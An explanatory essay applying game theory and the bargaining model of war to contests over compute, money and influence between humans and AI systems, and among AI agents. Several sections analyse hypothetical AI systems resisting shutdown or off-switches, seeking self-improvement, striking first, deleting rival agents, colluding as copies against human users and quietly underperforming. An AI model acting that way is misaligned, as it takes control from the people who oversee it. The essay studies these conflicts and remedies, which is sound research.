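# Scarce resources and cooperation between humans and AI systems, and among AI systems

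## What scarcity, competition and cooperation mean in these games

Humans and AI systems, or several AI systems, may want the same limited computing power, money or influence. Here, an AI system "wants" something if it acts to get it, whether or not it has any inner experience. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to work out how this competition affects the chances of cooperation. Besides scarcity, much depends on what a party gains by taking resources, what a fight would destroy and whether the parties expect to deal with each other again.

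### Rival resources

A resource is rival if one party's use takes it away from another. An hour on a particular AI chip is rival when one program fills the chip for that hour, leaving no room for others. The file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model is not rival, because its owner can copy it and still have the original. But each running copy needs its own chips, so copying the file doesn't relieve a shortage of computing power, usually called compute.

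A rival resource is scarce when the parties' demands on it add up to more than there is. If a cluster has 100 chips and enough work for 60, the chips are a rival resource but are not scarce. If enough work for 140 arrives, somebody has to wait, pay more or go without, and the users may start to compete, each trying to get a larger share at the others' expense.

Cooperation means acting so that all parties to the interaction do better than if each acted for itself alone. The cluster's users cooperate if they agree on a timetable and keep to it, even if they haggled over every slot, so competition and cooperation can happen together. The definition covers only the parties to the interaction, so two AI agents that agree to keep their bids for chip time low are cooperating with each other, at the expense of the chips' owner.

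Money is rival, meaning that two parties cannot spend the same dollar, but trade can leave both of them richer. Influence is harder to increase for everyone because it is relative. If a committee of ten gives an AI system an eleventh vote, each original member's share of the vote falls from 10 percent to about 9 percent, and adding more votes cannot give everyone a larger share. One side's gain in influence therefore tends to be the other's loss, which game theorists call zero-sum. But a committee can acquire new powers, which gives every member more to decide, and two members who care about different decisions can both benefit if each gives way on the decision they care less about.

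### How scarce compute is now

The supply of compute has grown quickly. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. These figures measure new capacity, which adds to the chips already running.

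A growing supply can still be scarce if demand grows faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve it was growing 3.4-fold, though these estimates are highly uncertain. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a large part of the world's supply, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a large open model, depending on the length of the requests. Estimated demand overlapped with that range, at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. A shortage would probably appear first in the long requests typical of AI agents.

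Reports from later in 2026 describe both a shortage and a surplus of chips. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, reported that Nvidia had indicated its production of chips and systems could fall short of customers' needs by roughly $100 billion in 2027. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Both can be true, since one kind of chip can be in short supply while another sits idle. Some firms have had to ration their compute. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, Anthropic made its subscribers' usage limits run down faster at peak hours, and OpenAI began to close its video generator Sora while use of its coding assistant surged. Compute is therefore scarce for particular buyers and at particular hours rather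 than worldwide.

These contests over chips and the electricity to run them are mostly among people and firms. The analyst Dylan Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects those two companies to outbid everyone else because they earn more from each unit of compute. But Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute currently goes to users other than the top laboratories. Countries compete too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the United States' share of the AI compute delivered since 2022 at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent.

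An AI system does not bid in these markets for itself. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that, under present law, the company that owns the system also owns all its time and any money it earns. AI systems compete mainly when they act as agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) on shared machines. Two agents that start jobs on the same cluster can each occupy chips that the other needs, even if their owners did not intend them to compete.

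### The prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how good the result is for that player. A game with two players and two choices each fits in a table of four cells.

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, built such a table for a conflict between humans and AI systems. They treat each side as one player, a simplification taken from models of war between states. Each player can attack or hold back. A human attack is anything that keeps an AI system from pursuing its goals, whether shutdown, retraining or total control. An AI attack is any strategy that might stop humans from pursuing theirs.

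| | AI systems attack | AI systems hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1000 each | humans 5000, AI systems 0 |
| Humans hold back | humans 0, AI systems 5000 | 3000 each |

If the AI systems hold back, humans get 3000 by holding back and 5000 by attacking. If the AI systems attack, humans get 0 by holding back and 1000 by attacking. Humans do better by attacking in both cases, and since the table is symmetrical, so do the AI systems. Both therefore attack and get 1000 each, although each would have got 3000 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

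Mutual attack is also the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A side that stopped attacking while the other continued would drop from 1000 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either side could raise its payoff from 3000 to 5000 by attacking. An equilibrium can therefore be worse for everyone than another outcome, as it is here, where each side gets 1000 instead of the 3000 it would get under mutual restraint.

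The numbers rest on four assumptions. A successful attacker can use resources that the loser would otherwise have consumed. Attacking uses up weapons, causes damage and risks a counterattack. Offence has the advantage over defence. Two attacks destroy more than one does, so the two sides together have 6000 if both hold back, 5000 after a one-sided attack and 2000 after a mutual one.

Compute is relevant to the first assumption. If a company's AI system is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those the company wants it to have, the company would rather give the chips to a system that serves the company better. The misaligned system achieves its own goals better if it keeps the chips.

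Salib and Goldstein chose these payoffs as an illustration. They write that only the relationship between the numbers matters. They consider present AI systems too weak for this kind of contest, so the table describes future systems of roughly human-level ability. Their argument that AI systems should have rights to make contracts and hold property starts from this table. They acknowledge that one could also model the situation as an assurance game or as chicken, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many conflicts and is the hardest of these games to escape.

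### Stag hunt and chicken

Small changes to the table produce both alternatives. Suppose an attack does so much damage that even an unopposed attacker gets 2500 instead of 5000. Holding back is now the best reply to a side that holds back, because it yields 3000 rather than 2500. Attacking is still the best reply to an attack. This game is called a stag hunt, or assurance game. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can leave to catch a hare alone.

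The difficulty in a stag hunt is trusting the other side to hold back. With these numbers, if one side thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, it expects 3000*p* from holding back and 2500*p* + 1000(1 − *p*) from attacking, so holding back is better only if *p* is above two thirds. Two sides with no wish to exploit each other can therefore still end up fighting if each thinks the probability that the other will hold back is below two thirds.

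A different change produces Chicken. A one-sided attack still gives the attacker 5000 and the other side 0, but mutual attack is now a disaster that leaves each side with −1000. Attack is still the best reply to restraint, but the best reply to attack is now to give way and get 0. The name comes from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Each side has a reason to look as if it will never back down, and the danger is that neither does.

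| Game | Both hold back | One attacks | Both attack | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3000 each | 5000 and 0 | 1000 each | both attack |
| Stag hunt | 3000 each | 2500 and 0 | 1000 each | both hold back, or both attack |
| Chicken | 3000 each | 5000 and 0 | −1000 each | one attacks, the other holds back |

The last column leaves out equilibria in which the players choose at random.

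### How scarcity changes the game

A shortage of compute can turn any of these games into another, but it makes a difference to a single encounter only if it changes some payoffs more than others. Suppose that chips become scarce and every chip-hour doubles in value. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma then double too, to 2000, 6000, 10,000 and 0. The stakes are higher, but the order of the payoffs is the same, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

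One way scarcity can change the game is by raising the gain from attacking. When chips are plentiful, an attacker wins little that it could not have rented, but in a shortage a rival's chips may be the only ones available. If the payoff to a one-sided attack in the stag hunt rises from 2500 to 3500, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and peace is no longer an equilibrium. The size of the change matters. Salib and Goldstein also try a version of their table in which the one-sided attacker gets 3999 instead of 5000, and it is still a prisoner's dilemma, because the payoff would have to fall below 3000 for restraint to be the best reply to restraint.

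Scarcity can also change how much each side loses in a fight. An owner can replace a wrecked data centre fairly soon if chips are easy to buy, but it may take years if they are scarce. If that extra loss lowers the payoff of mutual attack from 1000 to −1000, the prisoner's dilemma turns into chicken, where neither side wants to answer an attack with an attack. But a shortage may leave one party with little to lose. Salib and Goldstein describe a company that is not allowed to delete a misaligned model and instead gives nearly all its computers to a better-aligned successor. The old model then gains very little by holding back, so it loses less by fighting.

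Third, scarcity can affect cooperation by changing how much future rounds count. Parties that share a cluster for years have a reason to keep their promises, because a party that cheats now can expect the others to retaliate later. A party that expects to have no chips next month has hardly any such reason. Game theorists express this with the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts compared with this one. A long shortage could raise it by keeping the same parties together, and a severe one could lower it by forcing some of them out before the next round.

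These effects can work against each other in a single case. For example, a shortage might raise the payoff of a one-sided attack in Salib and Goldstein's original table from 5000 to 5500, while the damage from a mutual attack lowers its payoff from 1000 to −500. Each side then has more to gain from attacking a peaceful rival, but its best reply to an attack changes from fighting back to giving way, which makes the game chicken. Whether fighting increases or decreases depends on what each side believes about the other, which the amount of compute available does not determine.

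### Two pairings

The same tables can describe humans facing AI systems or AI systems facing one another. *Conflict*, part of a textbook on AI safety, lists the same obstacles to a negotiated settlement for both pairings: shifts in power, poor information about the rival, and goods that the parties cannot divide. But the players' positions differ considerably. A human owner can copy, retrain or shut down an AI system, and has the backing of the law. Two AI agents usually have no such power over each other. They may also be copies of one model. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with identical goals and the ability to coordinate amount to a single decision-maker, in which case there is no game between them.

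Cooperation between AI systems is therefore weak evidence of cooperation between humans and AI systems, and vice versa. A group of copies could divide a computing cluster among themselves without conflict and together keep human users off it. Two agents could each serve their own users faithfully and so compete with each other for every free chip. A finding about one pairing needs separate support before anyone applies it to the other.

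Theory can show what follows from stated payoffs, and experiments can show how particular people or AI models behave when a researcher sets those payoffs. Incidents can show that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, but they seldom show how common it is or whether scarcity caused it.

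## Why rivals over a fixed stock should prefer a deal, and when they fight instead

In the previous section's tables, each side could either attack or hold back. Rivals over chips, money or influence can usually also divide them. Political scientists study this choice with the bargaining model of war, which treats fighting as a destructive way to settle who gets what. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that because both sides lose something in a war, both would do better to agree beforehand on a division that matches their chances of winning and avoid those losses. An explanation of war therefore has to identify what kept the two sides from a deal that both preferred, not just show that each had something to gain from fighting.

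Fearon had states in mind, but the model requires only two parties that can fight over a stock. The parties could be humans and a group of AI systems, or two AI agents on one computing cluster, which might fight by cancelling each other's jobs.

### The range of deals

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses a version of the model in which a fight destroys a share *d* of the stock. Let the whole stock be worth 1. If A and B fight, A wins with probability *p*. The winner gets 1 − *d* and the loser gets nothing, so A can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

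A prefers peace if its peaceful share is larger than *p*(1 − *d*). B prefers peace if A's share leaves B more than (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), so A's share must be smaller than *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*. Both sides prefer any share for A between these two limits to a fight. These shares form the bargaining range, and its width is *d*, the amount that fighting would destroy.

If the sides are evenly matched and a fight would destroy a fifth of the stock, A can expect 0.4 of the stock from fighting, and any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves neither side worse off than a fight would. If A's chance of winning is 0.9, that range shifts to between 0.72 and 0.92. B then gets between 0.08 and 0.28, which is a poor deal but no worse than the 0.08 it could expect from a fight. An imbalance of power changes the terms of the deal, but the range is still 0.2 wide.

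Fearon lists three assumptions behind this result: there is a true probability that A would win, each side likes a guaranteed half of the stock at least as much as an even chance of getting all of it or none, and the parties can divide the stock as finely as they wish. To avoid a fight, the parties must also find a deal in the range and keep to it.

### What a dearer resource does

Fearon gives the example of two people who can divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so a fight is worth $30 on average to each. Both would rather accept any split that gives each of them more than $30 than fight.

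Suppose a shortage raises the value of the same stock to $1,000 while fighting still costs each side $20. A fight is now worth $480 to each, and the range runs from $480 to $520, only 4 percent of the stock. With fixed costs, the range's share of the stock equals the total cost of fighting divided by the stock's value, so scarcity can make that share very small but never zero.

A narrow range leaves less room for misjudgement. With $100 at stake, the two sides can still find a deal if their estimates of A's chance of winning differ by up to 40 percentage points. With $1,000 at stake, a difference of more than 4 points rules out a deal if each side is too optimistic about itself.

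This depends on the losses from fighting staying fixed. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the chips, the loss grows with the price of chips, and the range of deals both sides prefer to fighting remains a fifth of the stock at any price. Scarcity therefore does most harm where an attack takes few resources and leaves the contested stock intact. An AI agent that cancels a rival's jobs damages no chips and may use almost no resources, so the range between two such agents could be narrow from the start. An operator who shuts down any agent that does this gives agents more to lose by fighting and widens the range.

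### When the stock is too small for both

Scarcity can do more than narrow the range of deals if each party needs some minimum amount. Suppose two evenly matched parties each need at least 6 units to survive, and a fight destroys 2 units.

| Stock | Even split | Fight | Coin toss for the whole stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | both survive, with 7 each | winner survives with 12 | winner survives with 14 |
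| 10 | neither survives | winner survives with 8 | winner survives with 10 |
| 7 | neither survives | neither survives | winner survives with 7 |

Two rivals who each need 6 units to survive can share a stock of 14. With 10 units, no split keeps both alive, and an even split kills both. Fighting can then look better than sharing, because it gives each an even chance of survival. Sharing stops working as soon as the stock falls below 12. With only 7 units, fighting is pointless too, because it uses up 2 units and leaves the winner with 5, which is too few to survive.

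This case violates Fearon's assumption about risk, because a party that needs 6 units prefers an even chance of 10 to a certain 5. Powell answers that the parties still have a better option than fighting. They could toss a coin for all 10 units, which gives each the same chance of survival as a fight and leaves the winner with 10 units instead of 8.

The difficulty is that the loser of the toss will die if it honours the result, but still has an even chance of surviving if it fights. Powell compares this to arbitration, which is cheaper than a trial but settles nothing if the loser can go to court afterwards. He therefore classes disputes over indivisible things as commitment problems, in which a deal would suit both sides but at least one of them cannot be trusted to keep it.

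Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because rivals can often take turns or compensate each other. He notes that Mafia families apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. Two AI systems that each need a minimum number of chips could also take turns, because an owner can store a model's file and restart it later. Scheduling software can enforce a coin toss between them by giving the loser no chips until its turn, but the loser still has to trust somebody to restart it. Humans who need food or electricity to live cannot wait, so a severe shortage is harder to settle when they are one of the parties.

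### Disagreement about the odds

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI and Society*, 2025) applies the bargaining model to humans and AI systems. Like his paper with Salib, it concerns future AI systems of roughly human-level power, since much stronger ones might lose so little by fighting that they would not need a deal. Goldstein argues that three causes of war are especially likely between such systems and humans: disagreement about who would win, shifts in power, and a lack of focal points, the shared dividing lines that help enemies limit a war.

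Disagreement about who would win can prevent a deal when both sides are optimistic. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, B puts A's chance at 0.5, and a fight would destroy a fifth of the stock. A will then accept no less than 0.64 of the stock, and B will concede no more than 0.6, so no division satisfies both. In general, no deal is possible if A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's estimate of the same chance by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction of the stock a fight would destroy. Here the gap is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.25. A more destructive fight raises the threshold, so the parties can disagree more and still reach a deal.

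Goldstein gives several reasons why the odds would be hard to judge. A score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, does not translate into a chance of winning a war. Humans and AI systems have never fought a war, the weapons might be mostly digital, and developers have limited insight into how their systems reach decisions. Goldstein accepts that both sides might find the odds equally hard to judge and arrive at the same estimate, but adds that AI systems may analyse evidence differently from humans, and that many humans may assume AI systems will always be docile. If humans put their own chance of victory at 1 in the example above, a deal is possible only if the AI systems put the humans' chance at 0.75 or more.

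Fearon argues that two fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of each side's chances of winning, and that both would gain by sharing what they know. But each also wants good terms, so a weak party has a reason to claim that it is strong, and the other side has a reason to ignore the claim. A strong party may keep quiet because its plan depends on surprise. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff estimated an even chance if his forces attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence, but revealing how it expected to win would have made victory less likely.

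Hidden information is more likely to cause a fight when the resource is more valuable. In the $100 example, suppose A can make one final demand and does not know whether its chance of winning a fight is 50 or 60 percent, but B does. B will accept a demand for $70 in either case. B will accept a demand for $80 only if A's chance is 60 percent, and will otherwise fight, leaving A with an average of $30 in that case. If A thinks the two cases are equally likely, demanding $80 is worth $55 on average, so A demands $70. With $1,000 at stake and the same costs of fighting, B will accept a demand for $520 in either case, but demanding $620 is worth $550 to A on average. A therefore demands $620, even though this leads to a fight half the time.

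Better measurement could reduce this danger. Goldstein recommends tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. He also suggests designing AI systems to analyse data in ways similar to human reasoning, so that the two sides' estimates agree more often.

But information does not always bring peace. Powell points out that many civil wars continue long after both sides have learned how strong the other is, and that Britain moved towards war in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. An accurate test might show humans that AI systems are weak now but will soon be much stronger. That result would settle the disagreement about each side's odds of winning, but it would also give humans a reason to attack while they could still win.

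### Shifts in power

A power shift is a change over time in each side's chance of winning. Suppose there is a stock of 1 to divide this year and another stock of 1 next year. Humans would have a 0.9 chance of winning a war this year but only 0.1 next year, because AI systems are improving. A war destroys a fifth of the stock in each year, and the winner of a war this year takes what remains in both.

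If humans attack now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.44. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole stock, 1, this year. Next year they could expect only 0.08 from fighting, so AI systems that can dictate the terms will offer them 0.08, for a total of at most 1.08. Even if humans can dictate the terms next year, the AI systems will concede no more than 0.28, for a total of at most 1.28. Both totals are below 1.44, so humans do better by attacking now.

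Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 1.5 over the two years and AI systems 0.5 to a human attack now, from which the AI systems can expect only 0.16. But the deal would require the AI systems to leave humans half of next year's stock, and by then they could get 0.72 by fighting. They have no way to bind themselves to accept less. Fearon stresses that a declining side in this position fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, and that it need not fear a future attack to do so.

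Goldstein expects such shifts because more data and compute make AI systems more capable in fairly predictable steps, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI systems may speed up the development of their successors. AI systems that expect a preventive attack might also strike first.

The size and speed of the shift matter. In the two-year example, if AI systems can dictate next year's terms, humans gain by attacking only if their chance of winning falls below 0.55. A slower decline can also make room for a deal. Suppose there are nine yearly stocks and the humans' chance falls by 0.1 a year, from 0.9 to 0.1. Attacking at the start is worth 6.48 to them. The most that the AI systems could expect from fighting is 2, in the fifth year, when they have an even chance and five stocks are left. If the AI systems receive nothing for four years and then 0.08, 0.24, 0.40, 0.56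 and 0.72, humans keep 7, and neither side can gain by going to war at any point. If the humans' chance instead fell to 0.1 after the first year, the AI systems could expect 5.76 from fighting in the second, and peace would leave humans with at most 3.24, less than they could expect from attacking at the start.

Even a slow shift does not guarantee peace. If the AI systems could dictate the terms every year from the second onwards, humans could expect at most 6.12 from peace and would do better by attacking.

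The rising side can also offer to grow less. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) showed that even large and rapid shifts in power never lead to war in his model if the two sides have complete information and can bargain over the sources of their power. If the AI systems in the two-year example gave up enough capability to keep the humans' chance at 0.6 next year, humans could expect 1.48 from peace, slightly more than from attacking. The AI systems would get 0.52 instead of 0.16, so they would benefit too. This gives theoretical support to Goldstein's proposals to cap the growth of AI capabilities and restrict the use of AI systems to improve AI systems.

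Chadefaux also identifies obstacles to such bargains, including domestic politics and third parties, such as a second developer whose systems are not bound by a limit on the first's. His basic model assumes that the sources of power have no other value, which is untrue of compute, because the same chips can serve customers or train a stronger model. Unlike the declining states in these models, humans build the rising power themselves, so they could slow it without any AI system's consent, but only if competing firms and governments agreed to.

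### Bargains that themselves shift power

Some disputes are directly about power. Goldstein's examples are whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether humans may keep an off-switch. Permission to improve would strengthen the AI systems in every later negotiation, and accepting an off-switch would weaken them. He sees no obvious compromise, since even limited self-improvement brings a limited shift in power.

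In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) models two states bargaining over territory that makes whoever gains it more likely to win a later war. He found that this need not lead them to fight. If small gains in territory bring only small increases in power, one side gives up a little at a time and never does better by fighting. War becomes possible when even a small concession causes a sudden shift in power, for example by letting an army cross a river.

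Humans and AI systems might be able to bargain gradually over self-improvement if humans can grant it in small steps, such as slightly larger compute budgets, and if abilities do not jump between steps. An off-switch is harder to divide because it either works or does not, although humans could keep one for some systems and not others. Totschnig (2023) argues in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* that searching for ways to control a highly capable AI system could itself cause a catastrophe, because the system might come to see humans as a threat to its existence.

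Peaceful concessions can still end badly for the side that makes them. In Fearon's model, if a little more territory greatly improves a state's chance of winning a war, the weaker state gradually loses everything or nearly everything without fighting. If territory affects that chance less, the concessions lead towards a stable balance. Humans could therefore avoid a war with AI systems and still give away most of their influence through a series of individually acceptable concessions.

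### Surprise attacks and the cost of standing guard

Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another kind of power shift, because a side that chooses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to attack. Suppose each side would win with probability 0.65 if it struck first, and a fight would destroy a fifth of the stock. Each side can then expect 0.52 of the original stock from a surprise attack, so it needs at least that much from a deal to refrain from attacking. Together the two sides need 1.04 times the stock, so no division can satisfy both.

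Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been enough to start a war by itself, since the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before 1914. He thinks it more likely that the advantage narrows the range of deals both sides would accept and makes other bargaining problems worse. It could matter more between AI agents if the first to act can lock the other out of a computing cluster before anyone intervenes.

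Rivals may also fight because peace is expensive to maintain. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war. Powell shows that when both sides care enough about the future, at least one prefers to attack if their combined spending on defence is larger than the share a war would destroy. This condition holds if, for example, each side spends 12 percent of the stock on defence every year, for a total of 24 percent, and a war would destroy 20 percent. Compute that humans use to guard against AI systems counts as defence spending in this sense.

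### Missing focal points

A focal point is an option that stands out enough that each side expects the other to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who have to pick the same number without talking tend to pick 1. He argued that enemies limit wars in a similar way, by stopping at a coastline or by not using gas.

Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to show it too.

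Many familiar limits on war depend on the enemies being vulnerable in similar ways. Each side spares the other's civilians partly because it has civilians of its own. AI systems may have no civilians or territory, their data centres may be inside human cities, and germ weapons may not affect them. Humans might then have nothing comparable to spare in return for the safety of their cities.

Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two parties in a stag hunt would fail to reach the better outcome if coordination were their only problem, because they could simply talk. By this reasoning, humans and AI systems could agree on a limit even if no natural one existed. Talk may not be enough with Goldstein's payoffs, though, because a side that plans total war still gains if the other holds back, so it has reason to promise restraint anyway. But once both sides believe the agreement, neither gains by breaking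 it.

A lack of focal points is also a better explanation for why wars escalate than for why they start. If both sides expect a war to become total and destroy 60 percent of the stock instead of 20 percent, the bargaining range between equals widens from 0.4–0.6 to 0.2–0.8. Both sides then have more reason to avoid war, and they can disagree more about the odds of winning and still prefer a deal.

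### Remedies for each pairing

To create focal points, Goldstein suggests clearly separating civilian from military AI systems and publishing a list of penalties for hostile acts, which might match each human city to a particular computing cluster. He also suggests giving AI systems a physical territory, perhaps in Antarctica, which would create a border for both sides to respect. But a territory with its own data centres would also give AI systems power, so this could work against a cap on AI capabilities.

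His other proposals aim to make peace more attractive. They include giving AI systems the contract and property rights that he and Salib defend, which would make trade possible, and giving them a place in democratic institutions. The argument for the second proposal relies on the finding that democracies almost never fight each other. That evidence comes entirely from human states, and AI systems with votes might not behave as human voters do.

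Goldstein writes about war between humans and AI systems, but some of his remedies should carry over to pairs of AI systems. Better measurement would help two agents agree on what each could gain by fighting, and agents that can read each other's code might have less private information. Copies of one model should reach similar estimates if they have the same information. An operator can prevent a power shift between two agents on its own cluster by upgrading them together or by limiting each one's share of the chips. Focal points should also be easier to find, because agents that use the same machines can settle on equal shares or on running jobs in the order they arrived.

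Goldstein suggests building AI systems with a wide range of designs, so that they think in very different ways and find it hard to coordinate against humans. The same differences would make it harder for AI systems to judge each other's strength and recognise common limits. His proposal could therefore protect humans from a united group of AI systems but make fights among AI systems more likely.

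## What repeated dealings do to cooperation under scarcity

The threat of retaliation in later rounds can sustain cooperation between parties who would fight if they played only once, even if no court or operator enforces the deal. Scarcity can strengthen or destroy this effect, depending on how much a party gains by seizing the resource and whether the victim can still retaliate.

### How retaliation can keep the peace

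In Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, a player's payoff is 5000 for attacking alone (T), 3000 for mutual restraint (R) and 1000 for mutual attack (P). Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton showed in 1981 that more cooperative strategies do best when players meet repeatedly and remember each other's moves, as van Gelderen and Yorke-Smith recount in *Variability of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*. One such strategy, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move.

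The arithmetic is simpler for a harsher strategy called grim trigger: hold back until the other side attacks, then attack in every later round. If both sides follow it, each gets R in every round. With a discount factor of δ, this is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, or R/(1 − δ). A side that attacks gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

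δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With Salib and Goldstein's numbers, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.5. The discount factor reflects patience and the chance of another round, so two parties that care about the next round as much as this one need at least an even chance of reaching it. Scarcity can raise or lower this threshold.

| Effect of scarcity | T | R | P | Lowest δ that sustains peace |
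|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5000 | 3000 | 1000 | 0.5 |
| A one-sided grab gains more | 9000 | 3000 | 1000 | 0.75 |
| Peaceful shares shrink | 5000 | 2000 | 1000 | 0.75 |
| Mutual attack does more damage | 5000 | 3000 | −1000 | 0.33 |
| Every payoff doubles | 10,000 | 6000 | 2000 | 0.5 |

A short shortage can be more dangerous than a lasting one. If every payoff triples for this round only, an attacker gains 6000 now and still loses 2000 in each later round, so peace requires a discount factor of at least 0.75. If the payoffs triple permanently, the threshold stays at 0.5.

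When a grab is worth 9000, the parties could also take turns using everything. Each would then average 4500 a round, more than the 3000 it gets from restraint. The side that waits gets nothing now and 9000 in the next round, whereas fighting would give it 1000 every round. Waiting is better if the discount factor is above 0.125. A shortage that makes equal shares hard to sustain can therefore make rotation easy, provided that a party can miss a turn without lasting harm.

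Rotation is one of many stable arrangements. According to the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium of the repeated game can produce any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than it can guarantee itself. In the original table, each side can guarantee itself 1000 by always attacking. Permanent peace meets the condition, but so does a deal in which A attacks every fourth round and B doesn't retaliate, which gives A an average of 3500 and B 2250. Permanent fighting is also an equilibrium, however patient the two sides are. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't ensure that the parties will cooperate or that the terms will be fair.

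Retaliation also depends on noticing the attack. If a party can cheat for three rounds before the other finds out, the cube of the discount factor must reach the threshold, so the lowest workable discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.79 in the original game, and from 0.75 to 0.91 when a grab is worth 9000. Two agents on one cluster may detect cheating easily, because the scheduling software records who used which chips. Humans have a harder time telling whether an AI system is quietly doing its work badly.

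### Attacks that end the game

The folk theorem assumes that the victim of an attack will still be playing in the next round. Suppose instead that a successful grab removes the other side permanently, for example by deleting a model and all its backups. If the attacker then gets 5000 in every round, the grab is worth 5000/(1 − δ), while peace is worth 3000/(1 − δ). The grab is better at every discount factor δ, however patient the players are.

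If the attacker gets 5000 once and nothing afterwards, peace is better when the discount factor is above 0.4. More generally, if the attacker gets 5000 at first and Y in each later round, peace requires a discount factor of at least 2000/(5000 − Y). This minimum is 0.5 if Y is 1000 and 0.8 if Y is 2500. If Y is 3000 or more, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

The most important factor is therefore whether seized resources stay productive without the other side. Stolen chips are useful only while somebody supplies electricity, cooling and spare parts. An AI system that relies on humans for these things would have a low Y, which would rise as machines took over the work. Humans' Y could already be high, because a company that deletes a model keeps its chips and can run another model on them.

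If a failed attack leads to permanent fighting that yields 1000 a round, and a successful one yields 5000 a round, attacking is better whenever the chance of success is above one half, again at any discount factor. Such attacks should be rarer between AI agents on a supervised cluster, since the operator can restore a deleted agent from a stored file and shut down the one that deleted it.

### End dates, successors and copies

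A known last round can undo cooperation even if neither side can eliminate the other. In that round, neither side has future cooperation to lose, so both attack. Restraint in the round before then earns nothing later, so both attack there too, and so on back to the first round. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, attaches little importance to this argument because it can fail after small changes to the game, such as leaving the players unsure when the last round will be. The argument also requires a prisoner's dilemma, since in a stag hunt restraint is the best reply to restraint even in the last round.

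AI agents often have end dates, because a task finishes or a developer announces when it will retire a model. A retiring model has less reason to keep a bargain unless it cares what happens to its successor. If it values the successor's payoffs at 60 percent of its own, its discount factor is at most 0.6. A factor of 0.6 is enough for peace in the original game, but not when a grab is worth 9000. Similarly, a developer that breaks a promise to a model it is about to retire risks retaliation only if the successor finds out and acts on it.

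Copies of a model complicate retaliation because a victim may not know which copy attacked. If it punishes all of them, every copy loses its partners' cooperation after a single attack. That would deter copies with shared goals. But a copy that cares only about its own task gets the whole gain from attacking while the others bear most of the punishment, so their shared reputation becomes a resource that each copy can overuse.

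An agent with no memory of earlier rounds can carry out grim trigger or tit for tat only if somebody else keeps a record and the agent can reliably identify its partner. If agents meet a new partner in every round, and a fraction *m* of partners know who has cheated before and attack those agents, peace requires *m* times the discount factor δ to be at least the threshold. When 60 percent know, δ must be at least 0.83 in the original game. With a grab worth 9000, even a δ of 1 is not enough. An operator could make such records available to all its agents, but they would not identify a cheater that can return under a new name.

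### When patience makes a fight more likely

When one side is growing stronger, the other side can become more willing to attack if it cares more about the future. The two-year example of a power shift, in which humans' chance of winning fell from 0.9 to 0.1 and a fight destroyed a fifth of the stock, counted both years equally. If humans instead value next year's resources at δ times this year's, attacking now is worth 0.72 + 0.72δ to them, while peace is worth at most 1 + 0.08δ if AI systems can dictate next year's terms. Humans do better by attacking when δ is above about 0.44. Below that, the share they can get through peace this year matters more to them than being weaker next year.

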